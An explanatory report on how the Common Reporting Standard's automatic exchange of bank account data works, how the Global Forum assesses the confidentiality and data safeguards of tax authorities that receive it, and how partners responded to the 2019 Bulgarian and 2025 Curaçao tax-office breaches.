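# Data security and reciprocity as conditions for joining the automatic exchange of bank account information

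## What is automatic exchange of bank account information, and who may receive it?

In the automatic exchange of bank account information, tax authorities send each other data on financial accounts in bulk every year, without being asked. Banks and other financial institutions identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their accounts to the local tax authority, which forwards the data to its counterpart in that country. The rules are in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 mostly rich states) developed in 2014 at the request of the G20 group of large economies. The first exchanges followed in 2017, and the OECD now counts more than 120 committed jurisdictions, a term that includes territories such as Jersey and Hong Kong, which take part in their own right. Giorgos Pitsilis,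 head of Greece's revenue authority, told a meeting in Athens in October 2026 that authorities had exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts in 2024, with assets of nearly €13 trillion, as Dnews reported in *Πιτσιλής* (2026).

Tax authorities wanted this data because they had few other ways to see what their residents earned abroad. Employers report wages to the tax authority at home, but foreign banks had no such duty, and many financial centres protected their customers with secrecy laws. Under an older method that still exists, exchange on request, an authority must already know whom to ask about. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (EU Tax Observatory, 2026) cites an estimate that offshore financial wealth equals 7% of global GDP, and adds that taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of it before the reforms. The United States remains outside the CRS and relies on its earlier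 law, FATCA, under which foreign banks report on American account holders. The drafters of the CRS started from that model.

### One account, from Jersey to Ghana

Suppose Ama Mensah, an engineer living in Accra, opens an investment account with a bank in Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel with a large financial industry. Banks there use *The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Technical guidance notes* (2026), issued by the island's tax authority, Revenue Jersey. The bank must first establish Ama's tax residence, meaning the country whose law taxes her as a resident. Each country sets its own test. Ghana's tax residents include anyone present in the country for 183 days or more in a twelve-month period, according to the Ghana Revenue Authority's *Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Guide For Reporting Financial Institutions FAQ*.

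Ama fills in a self-certification form. The OECD, in *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, requires it to contain her name, home address, date of birth, every jurisdiction where she is a tax resident, and her taxpayer number in each. Accounts of any size need one. The bank then compares her answers with the identity papers it collected under anti-money-laundering rules. If Ama claimed to be a tax resident only of Jersey but her papers gave an address in Accra, the bank would have to obtain a reasonable explanation or a new form. The OECD allows a delay of up to 90 days in a few kinds of case, but Jersey requires its banks to obtain and check the form before they open the account.

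For an account that already existed when the rules began in 2016, the bank may have no such form, so it searches its own records. An address or telephone number in Ghana, or a standing instruction to transfer money to an account there, would count as a sign of residence in Ghana. For balances above $1 million, the bank also checks paper files and asks the customer's relationship manager. Ama could not escape a report by putting the money into a company that does little except hold investments, because the bank would have to identify the people who control the company and report them too.

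The bank has until 30 June to file its return for the year ending the previous 31 December. Revenue Jersey can fine it £300 for a late return and up to £300 per account for wrong or missing content. After receiving the returns, the authority sorts the accounts by country of residence and has until 30 September to send each partner the information on accounts held by its residents.

Revenue Jersey signs the file containing Ghana's share with its private key, so that Ghana can confirm who sent it. It then compresses the file, encrypts it with Ghana's public key so that only Ghana can open it, and uploads the package to the Common Transmission System, a network for tax authorities that went live in September 2017. According to the OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023), the network's operator can read only the routing details, and the network holds a package only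 as long as the recipient needs to collect it. Another control prevents an authority from sending a type of data to a jurisdiction with which it has no agreement. In 2023, 110 administrations used the network, which carried about 150,000 transfers a year, and the OECD was preparing to replace it before the supplier's contract ran out in November 2026.

The Ghana Revenue Authority downloads the package, decrypts it, checks the signature and replies with a message that accepts or rejects the file. It can then use the taxpayer number to match the record to Ama's file and compare the income with her tax return. Ghana taxes residents on their worldwide income, so interest she earned in Jersey belongs on that return. In its *Voluntary Disclosure Programme*, the Authority offered to waive penalties for residents who disclosed undeclared foreign accounts. It warned that it would use the data it had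 obtained to audit the rest, with penalties, interest and prosecution to follow.

### What the record contains

The list below combines the fields that Revenue Jersey and the OECD prescribe, with invented entries for Ama.

| Field | Ama's record |
|---|---|
| Name and home address | Ama Mensah, a street address in Accra |
| Date of birth | 3 May 1971 |
| Jurisdiction(s) of tax residence | Ghana |
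| Taxpayer number for each | Her Ghanaian number |
| Account number | The number the bank uses |
| Name and identifying number of the bank | The Jersey bank |
| Balance or value at year-end, or a note that the account closed | £180,000 |
| Interest, dividends and other income over the year | £6,400 |
| Gross proceeds from sales of investments | £22,000 |
| Type of account; whether new or pre-existing | Custodial; new |
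| Whether joint, and the number of holders | Not joint |
| Whether the bank holds a valid self-certification | Yes |

The last three rows come from a revision of the CRS. According to the Government of Jersey's *Automatic exchange of tax information*, the revised rules took effect there in January 2026, so the island's banks still reported on 2025 in the old format. The record shows what Ama has and what it earned, but it doesn't list individual payments, so a reader could not learn from it what she buys or whom she pays.

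That is enough to harm her if the wrong people get the record. It includes both her balance and her home address, so anyone with a stolen file of such records could sort it by balance to get a list of wealthy households and their addresses. Where criminals kidnap for ransom, they could use the list to choose victims. Ama's neighbours, and perhaps her relatives, may not know that she has £180,000 abroad.

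Leaked account information makes fraud easier. A caller who can recite a customer's full name, date of birth, taxpayer number, account number and latest year-end balance will sound very much like her bank, and could also try to impersonate her to the bank. The bank can issue a new account number after a leak, but she can't change her date of birth.

Political persecution is a different danger because the government receives the record directly and nobody has to steal it. If Ama were a journalist or an opposition politician, officials who wanted to put pressure on her would learn how much money she keeps beyond their reach, and at which bank. Encryption doesn't protect her from them, since they hold the key. She depends on legal limits on what the tax authority may do with the data and whom it may show it to, and on officials respecting those limits.

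Banks report every account that falls under the rules, whether or not the holder has declared it and paid the tax due. A receiving authority collects a new set of reports each year from dozens of partners. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), a critic of the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), wrote to the OECD's Secretary-General in August 2026 after a hack of French tax data, and listed its earlier letters about breaches elsewhere.

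### What a state needs to take part

The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) describes three requirements for each jurisdiction. One is a domestic law that obliges banks to identify foreign residents and report their accounts. Without such a law, a bank that passed on Ama's details might well breach its duty of confidence to her. Jersey adopted its regulations in 2015. Ghana passed an act in 2018 and amended it in 2023 to add penalties and rules against avoidance.

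A state also needs an international legal basis for its tax authority to send the data abroad. For nearly all exchanges, this basis is a treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, and an agreement under it between tax authorities (the CRS MCAA), which sets what they send and when. Before Jersey and Ghana can exchange data under the agreement, each authority must sign it, confirm that it has the necessary laws in place, supply a completed questionnaire on confidentiality and data safeguards, and name the partners with which it wants the agreement to apply. The agreement takes effect between two jurisdictions only once each has named the other.

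Finally, the state needs a technical system to collect reports from its banks and exchange files with other authorities. In Ghana, banks file through a web portal, where they can type in the details of a few accounts or upload a larger file in the OECD's format. Reviewers confirmed in findings published by the OECD that Ghana had connected to the Common Transmission System and fully met expectations on secure transmission.

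### Who may receive the data

A jurisdiction with these three things can send information. To receive it, the jurisdiction must also show that it will keep the data secure and use it only as the agreement allows, because the sender cannot take the data back. In Ama's example, encryption protects her record between Jersey and Accra, but once the Ghana Revenue Authority has opened the file, the record's safety depends on that authority's computers, staff and rules.

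The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes judges this. According to the OECD's page *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, it dates from 2009 and has 174 member jurisdictions, up from 172 in late 2025. All OECD and G20 countries belong to it, as do the financial centres, but most members are developing countries. The G20 asked for a standard and later for someone to monitor it, the OECD wrote the standard with G20 countries, and the Global Forum reviews how each jurisdiction applies it and gives technical assistance. The Forum is not independent of the OECD, which houses its secretariat in Paris, but members take part on an equal footing whether or not they belong to the OECD.

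Before a jurisdiction receives any data, the Global Forum assesses its confidentiality laws and information security, and it assesses them again afterwards. If the assessors find a substantive problem, the jurisdiction must fix it to start or continue receiving data. Senders rely on these assessments. Revenue Jersey, for example, treats the safeguards as in place if the Global Forum's reviewers have found the partner compliant.

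A country can send account data without receiving any. Ghana sent data to 56 partners in 2019, but those partners sent nothing back, which IFC Review's *Ghana Prepares to Begin 2nd Exchange of Automatic Information* (2020) linked to the confidentiality test. The Ghana Revenue Authority dates two-way exchange only from September 2022. The Government of Jersey lists 2017 as the first year for which the island's banks had to report residents of Ghana. If the banks followed that list, Revenue Jersey was collecting records like Ama's for several years before Ghana could receive them.

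In *The framework for the full AEOI reviews* (AEOI stands for automatic exchange of information), the OECD defines an "interested appropriate partner" as a jurisdiction that is interested in receiving information from another and meets the requirements on confidentiality and data safeguards. Jurisdictions that have committed to the CRS must exchange information with all such partners, and must put an agreement in place without undue delay once a partner expresses interest.

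The words "interested" and "appropriate" both matter to Ama and to Ghana. If the duty did not extend to every interested partner, Jersey could send data to a few powerful neighbours and ignore Ghana, which has much less to offer in return and much less power to apply pressure. If it extended to partners that were not "appropriate", Jersey would have to hand Ama's address and balance to any government that asked. Under the rule, a poor country that passes the assessment has the same claim on Jersey's data as a rich one, and a country that fails has no claim, however much tax it is losing. Reciprocity, the expectation that a state which receives data also sends it, comes from the agreements rather than the definition. They require an exchange for a given year only if both sides had reporting laws in effect for that year.

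A sender also has some discretion. Under the multilateral agreement, Revenue Jersey may immediately suspend exchange with a partner by written notice if it determines that the partner has seriously breached the agreement, for instance by failing to protect the data.

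## What must a tax authority prove about data security before it receives anything?

The Global Forum reviews each jurisdiction in the automatic exchange against three core requirements. Core Requirements 1 and 2 cover collecting and sending account data. Core Requirement 3 covers protecting the data after it arrives, and a jurisdiction must meet this requirement to receive any data.

The OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* (current version October 2024) requires a jurisdiction to keep exchanged information confidential and safe, and to use it in line with the agreement under which it was obtained. The OECD divides this into a legal framework (Core Requirement 3.1), information security management (3.2), and penalties and procedures for breaches (3.3), which together contain nine sub-requirements.

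| Sub-requirement | What the jurisdiction or its tax authority must have |
|---|---|
| 3.1.1 Legal framework | Laws that protect taxpayer information, including data from abroad, and allow access, disclosure and use only in specific, limited circumstances that match the treaty |
| 3.2.1 Overall security management | A written policy that senior managers own; defined roles and reporting lines; a clear understanding of how the data moves through the office; risk management; plans for keeping services running |
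| 3.2.2 Human resources | Vetting of applicants, employees and contractors; regular training; procedures for people who leave or change jobs |
| 3.2.3 Physical security | Secure perimeters outside and inside the premises, with access controls for staff, visitors and contractors |
| 3.2.4 IT system security | Management of equipment and software from purchase to disposal; controls on devices, servers and internet access; access to data only for those who need it |
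| 3.2.5 Protection of information | Procedures for naming, classifying, handling, sharing, storing, retaining and destroying documents |
| 3.2.6 Operations | Monitoring, alerts and logs; a process for finding weaknesses; incident management; audit |
| 3.3.1 Penalties | Significant penalties for improper access, disclosure or use |
| 3.3.2 Breach handling | Procedures to report and investigate suspected breaches, apply penalties, prevent a repeat and notify partner authorities |

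### Who may see the data, and for what purpose

Sub-requirement 3.1.1 tests a country's laws. Under Article 22 of the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, Ghana may show Ama's record only to people and bodies, including courts, that assess, collect or enforce taxes, handle related prosecutions and appeals, or oversee that work. Ghana may use the record for any other purpose only if Jersey's law allows it and Revenue Jersey agrees. If an old Ghanaian statute let any minister demand a taxpayer's file, it would conflict with the treaty, and the tax authority could not fix that conflict with better locks or software.

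The treaty allows some uses beyond tax. According to the OECD's *2024 Global Forum Annual Report* (2024), Latin American members are working on ways to use exchanged information against money laundering, terrorist financing and corruption, and in customs matters. Each agency that lawfully obtains a record is another place it could leak from. But the security requirements apply to tax administrations and other authorities that process the exchanged data, so they probably wouldn't cover a police force that received a few records with the sender's consent.

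The same body of law must include penalties for improper access as well as for disclosure and misuse, so an official who looks up a cousin's account out of curiosity is liable even if he tells nobody. The OECD expects jurisdictions to consider administrative, civil and criminal penalties.

### How an office meets the ISO/IEC 27000 series "or an equivalent"

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 27000, a family of standards for information security management. The website ISO27001security lists the main ones, including ISO/IEC 27001:2022, which contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC 27002:2022, which covers controls. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a lock, an encryption rule or a second signature.

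To meet ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation has to decide which information and systems to cover, list what could go wrong with them, and choose how to deal with each risk. An annex lists 93 possible controls, and the organisation must state in writing which it uses and why it leaves out the others. Managers then have to check, through measurements, internal audits and regular reviews, whether the controls work, and correct those that don't. A tax office with an excellent firewall would still fall short if nobody there could explain which risk it addressed, who looked after it, or when it was last tested.

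The Global Forum allows an authority to follow the ISO series, another equivalent standard, or its own government's framework if that is equivalent. The authority must show the assessors that its framework is consistent with the series. The terms of reference do not mention a certificate, which accredited auditors can give organisations as proof that they conform to ISO/IEC 27001. A government with a mature security code can therefore keep it, but the assessors must judge for themselves whether it is equivalent.

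The official commentary on the CRS model agreement lists a minimum set of controls, and the terms of reference add strategic planning, governance, and controls that fit the authority's own systems and risks. Two authorities can therefore pass with different arrangements. An authority where three officials open the exchange files on one isolated network can reasonably have fewer controls than one that feeds the data into software used by 5,000 auditors.

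Much of the work is producing evidence. For the rule about officials who leave, an authority needs a written procedure and someone to carry it out, but it should ideally also keep records that let an assessor compare the date each official left with the date a colleague closed that person's account. For the rule on destroying information, it needs to know how long it may keep foreign data and be able to show that it deleted the backup copies too.

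The OECD's *Confidentiality and Information Security Management Toolkit* (2020), which the Global Forum's secretariat wrote mainly for developing countries, explains each sub-requirement. The secretariat presents it as a general guide that does not cover the international standards exhaustively, and leaves each jurisdiction to fit its arrangements to its own risks. Some items have different numbers in the current terms of reference. For example, the toolkit puts passwords and doors together under 3.2.3 as "access controls", while passwords now come under 3.2.4. Tax administrations in Latin America have a newer handbook, *Guide for the Protection and Ethical use of Information* (Revilak De la Vega, Rodríguez Calderón and colleagues, 2025), which includes a section on implementing the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

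### A small office with shared passwords

A hypothetical tax administration on a small island has 40 employees. Officials share a handful of passwords to the taxpayer database, which keeps no record of who opened which file, and nobody on the staff is in charge of security. The office is otherwise sound. The island's tax secrecy act follows the treaty and makes leaking punishable by prison, and a guard checks visitors at the door.

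The office meets 3.1.1 and 3.3.1, and probably 3.2.3. Its shared passwords breach 3.2.4, which requires an authority to control access by "need to know" and "least privileged access". Officials should be able to open only the files their job requires, and do only what the job requires with them, so that someone who only has to read records can't alter or export them. The office can't apply these rules when twelve people use the same password. The missing logs breach 3.2.6, because without them the office can't detect unauthorised access. Nobody is in charge of security, so the office has no defined roles or reporting lines (3.2.1). It has probably not trained its staff (3.2.2) or written rules for storing and destroying files (3.2.5).

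The office also fails 3.3.2, although this is less obvious. Suppose it had already received foreign data, and a resident complained that a neighbour knew the balance of her account in Jersey. The office would have to find out who had looked at her record. It could not do this without logs, and even with them it would learn only that somebody had used the password for "audit2", so it could not prosecute anyone under its strict secrecy act. It would also have to notify Revenue Jersey of the breach without knowing how many other records the culprit had opened. Three gaps in the office's arrangements would thus make it fail six of the nine sub-requirements.

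To repair this, the office could follow the six steps in the OECD toolkit. It would first set the scope by tracing the path of a foreign file through the building. One official downloads and decrypts it, a program loads it into the database, auditors look up records and print some of them, and a nightly backup copies everything. Each of these points needs protection, including the printer. Next, the head of the administration would adopt a security policy and make somebody responsible for it. The terms of reference do not prescribe a job title, so an existing official could take this on, preferably not the one who runs the computers, who would be checking their own work. The new security officer would then list the risks, from a stolen laptop to an auditor who sells data.

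The office would then turn that list into specific rules and changes. It would give each official a personal user account, restrict the foreign data to the four people who work with it, and close accounts on the day their holders leave. It would switch on logging and store the logs where the system administrator can't alter them. Somebody would have to read the logs or set up an alert for cases such as one account opening 500 records in an hour. The office would also write down how long it keeps foreign data, whom staff must call if they suspect a breach, and who then informs the partner authorities. Finally, it would train staff and then check whether they follow the rules. An office without an auditor could ask the government's audit office to do the check.

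Personal user accounts would cost the office little. Continuous monitoring is much harder, because an office of 40 people can't staff a night shift, so it would probably turn to the government's central IT department or a private supplier. It would then need a service agreement that covers security, and the vetting rules would extend to contractors. The Global Forum gives tax authorities guidance on the secure use of cloud services on request. A policy might take a few weeks to write, but the office would need longer to build up the logs and audit findings to show that it works.

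### How the Global Forum assesses an authority

The jurisdiction first describes how it manages exchanged data, from arrival to destruction, so that the assessors examine the right operations. The secretariat also has a questionnaire that follows the structure of the requirements, and it gives this only to authorised persons in each jurisdiction.

A team of information security experts from other members' tax administrations then carries out the assessment with the secretariat's support. The Global Forum ran orientation sessions for these experts in June and October 2024 to help them work consistently. The United Kingdom's tax authority tells its staff, in the guidance page *Protection on human rights grounds*, that "independent experts" do this work and consider both an authority's policies and how effective they are in practice.

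The experts are independent of the authority they assess, but their employers belong to the same exchange, which could bias their judgement either way. They have reason to be strict because their own governments will have to send data to the country if it passes, but also reason to be lenient because those governments want a large network and other members will assess them in turn. However, a security specialist from a tax administration knows from daily work where taxpayer data tends to leak, which an outside auditor might take a long time to learn.

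It is less clear whether the experts visit the office. According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2024 Update* (2024), on-site visits are part of the deeper reviews of effectiveness, in which assessors interview officials and banks about the reporting of accounts. Its summary of the confidentiality assessments does not mention visits. A visit would make a difference for some of the sub-requirements, because an assessor can read an access policy remotely but would have to be on site to notice that the door to the server room was propped open.

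If the team finds weaknesses, it recommends improvements. A jurisdiction awaiting its first exchange must make them before the assessment can end satisfactorily and data can flow, and the secretariat offers technical help. A recommendation alone doesn't stop data going to a jurisdiction that already receives it, but the jurisdiction may have to fix the problem to keep its clearance, depending on the risk. If the problem is serious, the Global Forum can suspend the clearance until assessors are satisfied that the jurisdiction has solved it.

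The Global Forum first assessed the early participants between 2015 and 2017, before they exchanged anything. At that stage, assessors could examine only how an authority handled its own taxpayers' files and how it planned to handle foreign ones. They therefore returned between 2019 and 2024 to assess how well the authority protected the foreign data it had received and was using. Countries that join later go through both assessments.

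A further round of assessments began in 2025, using a stricter method that members adopted in October 2024 because technology and cyber threats were changing quickly. According to the OECD, a jurisdiction enters this round after completing its post-exchange assessment. The same framework now covers the exchange of crypto-asset data, which most participants in that scheme plan to start in 2027.

Jurisdictions that only send data, as Ghana did at first, have their own version of both stages. They hold their banks' reports before sending them abroad, and a thief could steal the reports during that time.

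An assessment can matter beyond bank accounts. The bodies that monitor the exchange of tax rulings and of country-by-country reports, in which multinational companies break down their profits and taxes, may rely on the same findings. The OECD presents this as a way to save costs. It also means that an office like the one on the invented island might lose access to several kinds of data because of the same shared passwords.

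### What the public can see

By late 2024, more than 115 jurisdictions had completed a pre-exchange assessment, and around 80 of them had also completed a post-exchange one, according to the OECD's annual report. Completing an assessment probably means passing it, since the assessors don't conclude a satisfactory assessment until the jurisdiction has made the necessary improvements, but the OECD doesn't say so explicitly. In the report's account of the assessments, the OECD also doesn't give the number of jurisdictions that the Global Forum refused or delayed, or that had to fix problems before they could receive data.

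The Global Forum does not publish the results, saying they are confidential. This is easy to defend for the detailed findings, because a report that an authority stores foreign account data on servers with outdated software would help hackers. The argument is weaker for a list showing only when each jurisdiction last passed. An attacker might infer from a missing name that a country was worth attacking. But a failing country that has never received data has no foreign records to steal, though it does hold its own residents' tax files.

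The secrecy is unusual for the Global Forum, which publishes named results for its other reviews. According to the OECD news release *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (December 2025), 97% of the 118 jurisdictions under review had legal frameworks for the exchange that were fully or substantially in order. Of 108 jurisdictions given a first review of how well the exchange worked in practice, 68 were "On Track", 19 "Partially Compliant" and 21 "Non-Compliant". The release gives no such figures for confidentiality. The public can therefore find out that a country supervises its banks' reporting badly, but not how well it protects the data it receives.

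The one public rating on a closely related subject comes from the Global Forum's reviews of the older exchange on request, which rate confidentiality among other elements. The OECD reported in 2024 that few jurisdictions still had difficulties with it. The rating is useful evidence about a country's confidentiality law and general habits. But an authority that handles a few dozen requested files a year well could still be unprepared for bulk data on tens of thousands of accounts. The Global Forum set up its separate assessments because the yearly bulk exchange carries its own risks.

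Outsiders must otherwise infer whether a country has passed the confidentiality test from who sends data to whom. The trade press, for example, noticed that Ghana had sent data for years without receiving any, and connected this with the test. Governments also revise their lists of partners. A headline from the tax news service Orbitax announced that Switzerland had updated its list to include reciprocal exchange with Curaçao. Such a change shows that data may now flow in both directions, but not whether Curaçao had just satisfied the assessors or had decided that it wanted the data.

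This means Ama has to rely on other people's judgements. Revenue Jersey goes by the assessors' findings, and the assessors had to rely on evidence that came largely from the Ghana Revenue Authority. She can read the standard they applied, but she can't read or challenge their findings.

### Why the members want a common test

María José Garde, then chair of the Global Forum, and Zayda Manatta, the head of its secretariat, wrote in the toolkit's preface that governments would not have endorsed the automatic exchange without its extensive rules on confidentiality and security. The OECD argues that taxpayers expect governments to treat their personal data with the highest standards of care, and that tax authorities need assurance that their partners always meet those standards. A state that doubts its partners' data security will hesitate to send them data, and its residents and banks will have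 good grounds to object if it sends the data anyway.

One reason for using a single shared assessment is that it requires far fewer inspections. At the end of 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data. If each had to inspect the other 115, they would carry out 13,340 inspections, and a small tax administration would have to answer 115 sets of questions about its data security instead of one. Small countries also benefit when they are the ones sending data, because they couldn't afford to send security experts around the world.

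A common test also protects the receiving country. If each sender set its own standard, a financial centre that didn't want to give up its clients' data could always find a fault in a poorer partner's security and use it to avoid the duty to exchange with every interested appropriate partner.

Jersey sends Ghana the records of Ghana's residents, so a theft in Accra would expose Ama but not a Jersey bank's customers in France. Ghana's government could argue that, because the danger falls mainly on its own residents, it should decide whether the extra tax is worth the risk, as it does with the tax files it already holds. But Ama did not make that choice, and Jersey's law compels her bank to hand over the data, so Jersey is partly responsible for where her record goes. Refusal also harms the people the test protects, because they depend on the taxes that their government fails to collect. The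 argument for the test is strongest when an authority can repair its weaknesses within a year or two, and much weaker if it has to wait a decade.

### What assessors can learn from one review

A team of experts can learn a lot in one review. They can read the secrecy law and the penalties, check whether the authority has a security policy and a person in charge of it, and ask for proof that staff have been trained. If the authority already uses foreign data, they can also ask for logs and records of past incidents. An office with shared passwords and no logs would struggle to hide this from a competent assessor who asked to see the list of user accounts.

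Assessors can't know what will happen after they finish. A new finance minister might cut the IT budget, the security officer might resign, or researchers might discover a flaw in software that was thought safe on the day of the assessment. The early assessments took place between 2015 and 2017 and the post-exchange assessments between 2019 and 2024, so a jurisdiction may have waited from two to nine years between them. Hackers' methods and the software that tax offices use changed greatly over that time.

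Logs and audits protect better against a dishonest clerk than against a dishonest government. If a president's office ordered the tax authority to hand over the foreign account records of opposition politicians, the people responsible for investigating the misuse and reporting it to partners would work for the same government, and the security officer might well receive the order personally. Assessors can check that the law forbids such a transfer, but they can't reliably tell from a questionnaire whether officials would refuse.

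To close some of the gap between assessments, the Global Forum introduced a monitoring mechanism alongside the round that began in 2025. It checks that authorities keep up key cyber-security controls and make the improvements that earlier assessors recommended. This should catch an office that let its defences lapse soon after passing, or that promised to replace its shared passwords and never did. It will be less useful against an attacker who gets in through a weakness that nobody knew about. The OECD conceded in the toolkit that nobody can entirely rule out a compromise of tax administrations' data, so the Global Forum also has a procedure for informing partners of a breach and reassessing the authority's security.

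## What happens when a country that passed the assessment is breached?

When thieves steal foreign account data from a tax authority that has passed the assessment, other governments can stop sending that authority data. Any partner can do so alone under the multilateral agreement, and the Global Forum can do so for all partners at once by suspending the authority's clearance to receive data. Both measures affect only future deliveries, and nobody can recall the files the authority already holds or the copies the thieves have made.

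### Who can stop the data, and on what evidence

If hackers broke into the Ghana Revenue Authority, Revenue Jersey could suspend exchange with Ghana on finding "significant non-compliance", which includes failures to protect the data. Revenue Jersey would decide this itself, without needing a court ruling or the consent of other partners.

A partner country would probably hear of the breach through an official channel. The Swiss Federal Council's *Prüfmechanismus zur Sicherstellung der standardkonformen Umsetzung des automatischen Informationsaustauschs über Finanzkonten* (2020), the cabinet's report to parliament on Switzerland's exchange partners, describes this channel. The secretariat that serves the agreement's members must tell all of them about any breach of confidentiality or failure of safeguards. People whose data has leaked can also report provable violations to the secretariat.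 Swiss officials look for further evidence in Global Forum reviews and news reports, and ask their embassies and the banks what they know.

Each state decides who may suspend the exchange. In Switzerland, only the Federal Council, the country's cabinet, could do so in 2020. An amendment in force since January 2021 requires the responsible authority to suspend exchange on its own for as long as a partner fails the OECD's confidentiality and security requirements, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act on the International Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2015). To suspend for any other reason, it still needs the Federal Council's consent.

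A suspension by the Global Forum has a wider effect, because it ends every participant's duty to send data to the authority. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) gives the terms of one suspension. The Global Forum sent data security experts to Bulgaria, and the duty to send data would resume only after a satisfactory review and after the country had fixed the weaknesses. The OECD attributed the decision to the Global Forum but did not name the committee or official who made it.

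Partners tend to use the two powers together. A financial centre that suspends exchange with a poorer country can then point critics to the Global Forum's decision, and partners may also wait for the Global Forum before they resume.

The date of a breach matters because authorities send the data once a year, by 30 September. If hackers strike in July, partners have about eleven weeks to withhold the next delivery, but if they strike in October, the breached authority has just received a full year's records, and suspending the exchange would withhold no data for almost a year.

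A suspension may delay the delivery of account information without cancelling it. In 2020, Aruba and Grenada had committed to two-way exchange but did not yet fully meet the security requirements. The Swiss government explained that year that Swiss banks still had to report accounts held by residents of the two jurisdictions, and that the Swiss tax administration kept the records until the Global Forum had confirmed that the shortcomings were fixed. Keeping the records makes the tax easier to recover later, but the sender has to protect a growing store of them in the meantime.

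### Bulgaria, 2019

On 15 July 2019 the media received data that a hacker had taken from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. The agency found that the hack had reached 3% of its databases. According to the trade publication Tax Notes, the leak still included data on about 4 million living Bulgarians, more than half of the population, and 1.1 million who had died. The stolen files contained names, addresses, personal identification numbers, and tax and social security information.

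Bulgaria confirmed that the leak also included data from abroad, exchanged under the CRS agreement and the EU's directive on tax co-operation. EU officials told Tax Notes that it also included value-added tax (VAT) data and information from Eurofisc, the EU's network against VAT fraud. Donal Godfrey, then acting head of the Global Forum's secretariat, called it the first breach of CRS data and the most serious breach that the Forum knew of.

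Account holders in other countries were among the victims. The Canada Revenue Agency said that a small number of Canadians with accounts in Bulgaria were affected, along with Bulgarians who had accounts in Canada. Belgium and Switzerland reported victims in the equivalent two groups.

A suspension does not protect these groups equally. Swiss authorities had sent Bulgaria the records of its residents' accounts in Switzerland, so Switzerland could protect those people from a second leak by sending nothing more. The records of Swiss residents' accounts in Bulgaria came from Bulgarian banks, which would keep reporting to the same agency whatever Switzerland withheld.

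Belgium told Tax Notes that it had immediately stopped all automatic exchange with Bulgaria. Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and VAT data and said it would resume fully once Bulgaria had restored its safeguards. The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the breach, according to the OECD, and by 29 August its experts had been in Bulgaria for more than a month.

Switzerland suspended the exchange with Bulgaria on 20 September, as its State Secretariat for International Finance announced in *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). The law at the time required the Federal Council to approve the decision formally, which took until 67 days after the leak. The delay did no harm because Switzerland was not due to send its data on 2018 until the end of September. The Swiss said that Bulgaria would receive data from its partners again only after the Global Forum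 had validated the repairs.

Bulgaria seems to have kept sending data to its partners, although Godfrey told Tax Notes that all CRS exchanges between them had stopped. The OECD counts 60 partners to which Bulgaria sent data in 2018, 65 in 2019 and 71 in 2020. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland received data from 75 countries in 2019 but sent none to 12 of them, including Bulgaria. This fits the OECD's statement, which mentions only the duty to send data *to* Bulgaria, so Bulgaria still had to send data to its partners after losing theirs.

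It is harder to establish when Bulgaria began receiving data again. It was still cut off from a related exchange in mid-December 2019, when its tax agency told companies that it would send multinationals' country-by-country reports abroad but receive none, according to Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020). The OECD's yearly figures don't show when Bulgaria began receiving bank account data again, because they count only what each jurisdiction sends. Bulgaria's figures rise every year from 2018 to 2025, despite the interruption.

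The Swiss government concluded in May 2020 that the case showed the Global Forum's breach mechanism works promptly and effectively. Partners did stop sending data within weeks, in time to withhold the September delivery, and Bulgaria had strong reasons to repair its systems. But the Global Forum couldn't do anything for people whose records were already circulating. Bulgaria was working with its partners to notify them, and its tax agency was reportedly fined about BGN 5.1 million (€2.6 million).

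The breach also revealed a weakness in the assessment, because Bulgaria had to pass it before receiving the records that were stolen. The OECD promised to apply any lessons to its reviews of every jurisdiction, and stressed that the hackers had not got in through the Common Transmission System.

### Curaçao, 2025

Curaçao, a self-governing Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, sent account data to 78 partners in 2024. The OECD's table for 2025 has a note in place of a number, stating that Curaçao has temporarily suspended exchanges while it reviews its confidentiality and data safeguards. The OECD does not explain what prompted the review.

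The probable cause is a ransomware attack on the island's tax office on 24 July 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The finance minister first revealed the attack on his personal Facebook page, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack Cripples Curaçao Tax Office* (2025). Experts came from the Netherlands to help. About two weeks after the attack, the office said it was back to normal, according to The Record's *Dutch Caribbean islands respond to cyberattacks on courts, tax departments*.

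It is unclear whether the attackers copied anything. According to NL Times' *Ransomware attacks cripple government services across Dutch Caribbean islands*, the finance ministry said that they had not compromised any confidential information, but investigators were still examining the attack at the time. A Dutch national report on cybersecurity, published later that year, left the question open, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack on Curaçao Tax Office Highlights Growing Cyber Risks* (2025). In Curaçao Chronicle's *Cybersecurity Firm Tozetta* (2025), a security company says that it warned the tax office about critical weaknesses in 2024. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells security services, but if it is right, the office had a year to fix them.

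No official account connects the attack to the suspension, but a letter to the OECD suggests they may be linked. In *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission*, Noseda (2025) wrote on 21 October 2025 that one participating jurisdiction had confirmed that it was no longer transferring data to a partner "as the Global Forum is investigating a possible security incident". Filippo Noseda is a partner at the law firm Mishcon de Reya and a long-standing opponent of the CRS. He named neither jurisdiction, but the date fits, and Curaçao is the only jurisdiction for which the OECD's table mentions a suspension over data safeguards. If he meant Curaçao, the Global Forum and at least one partner had also acted, although the OECD's note might suggest that the island simply chose to withdraw.

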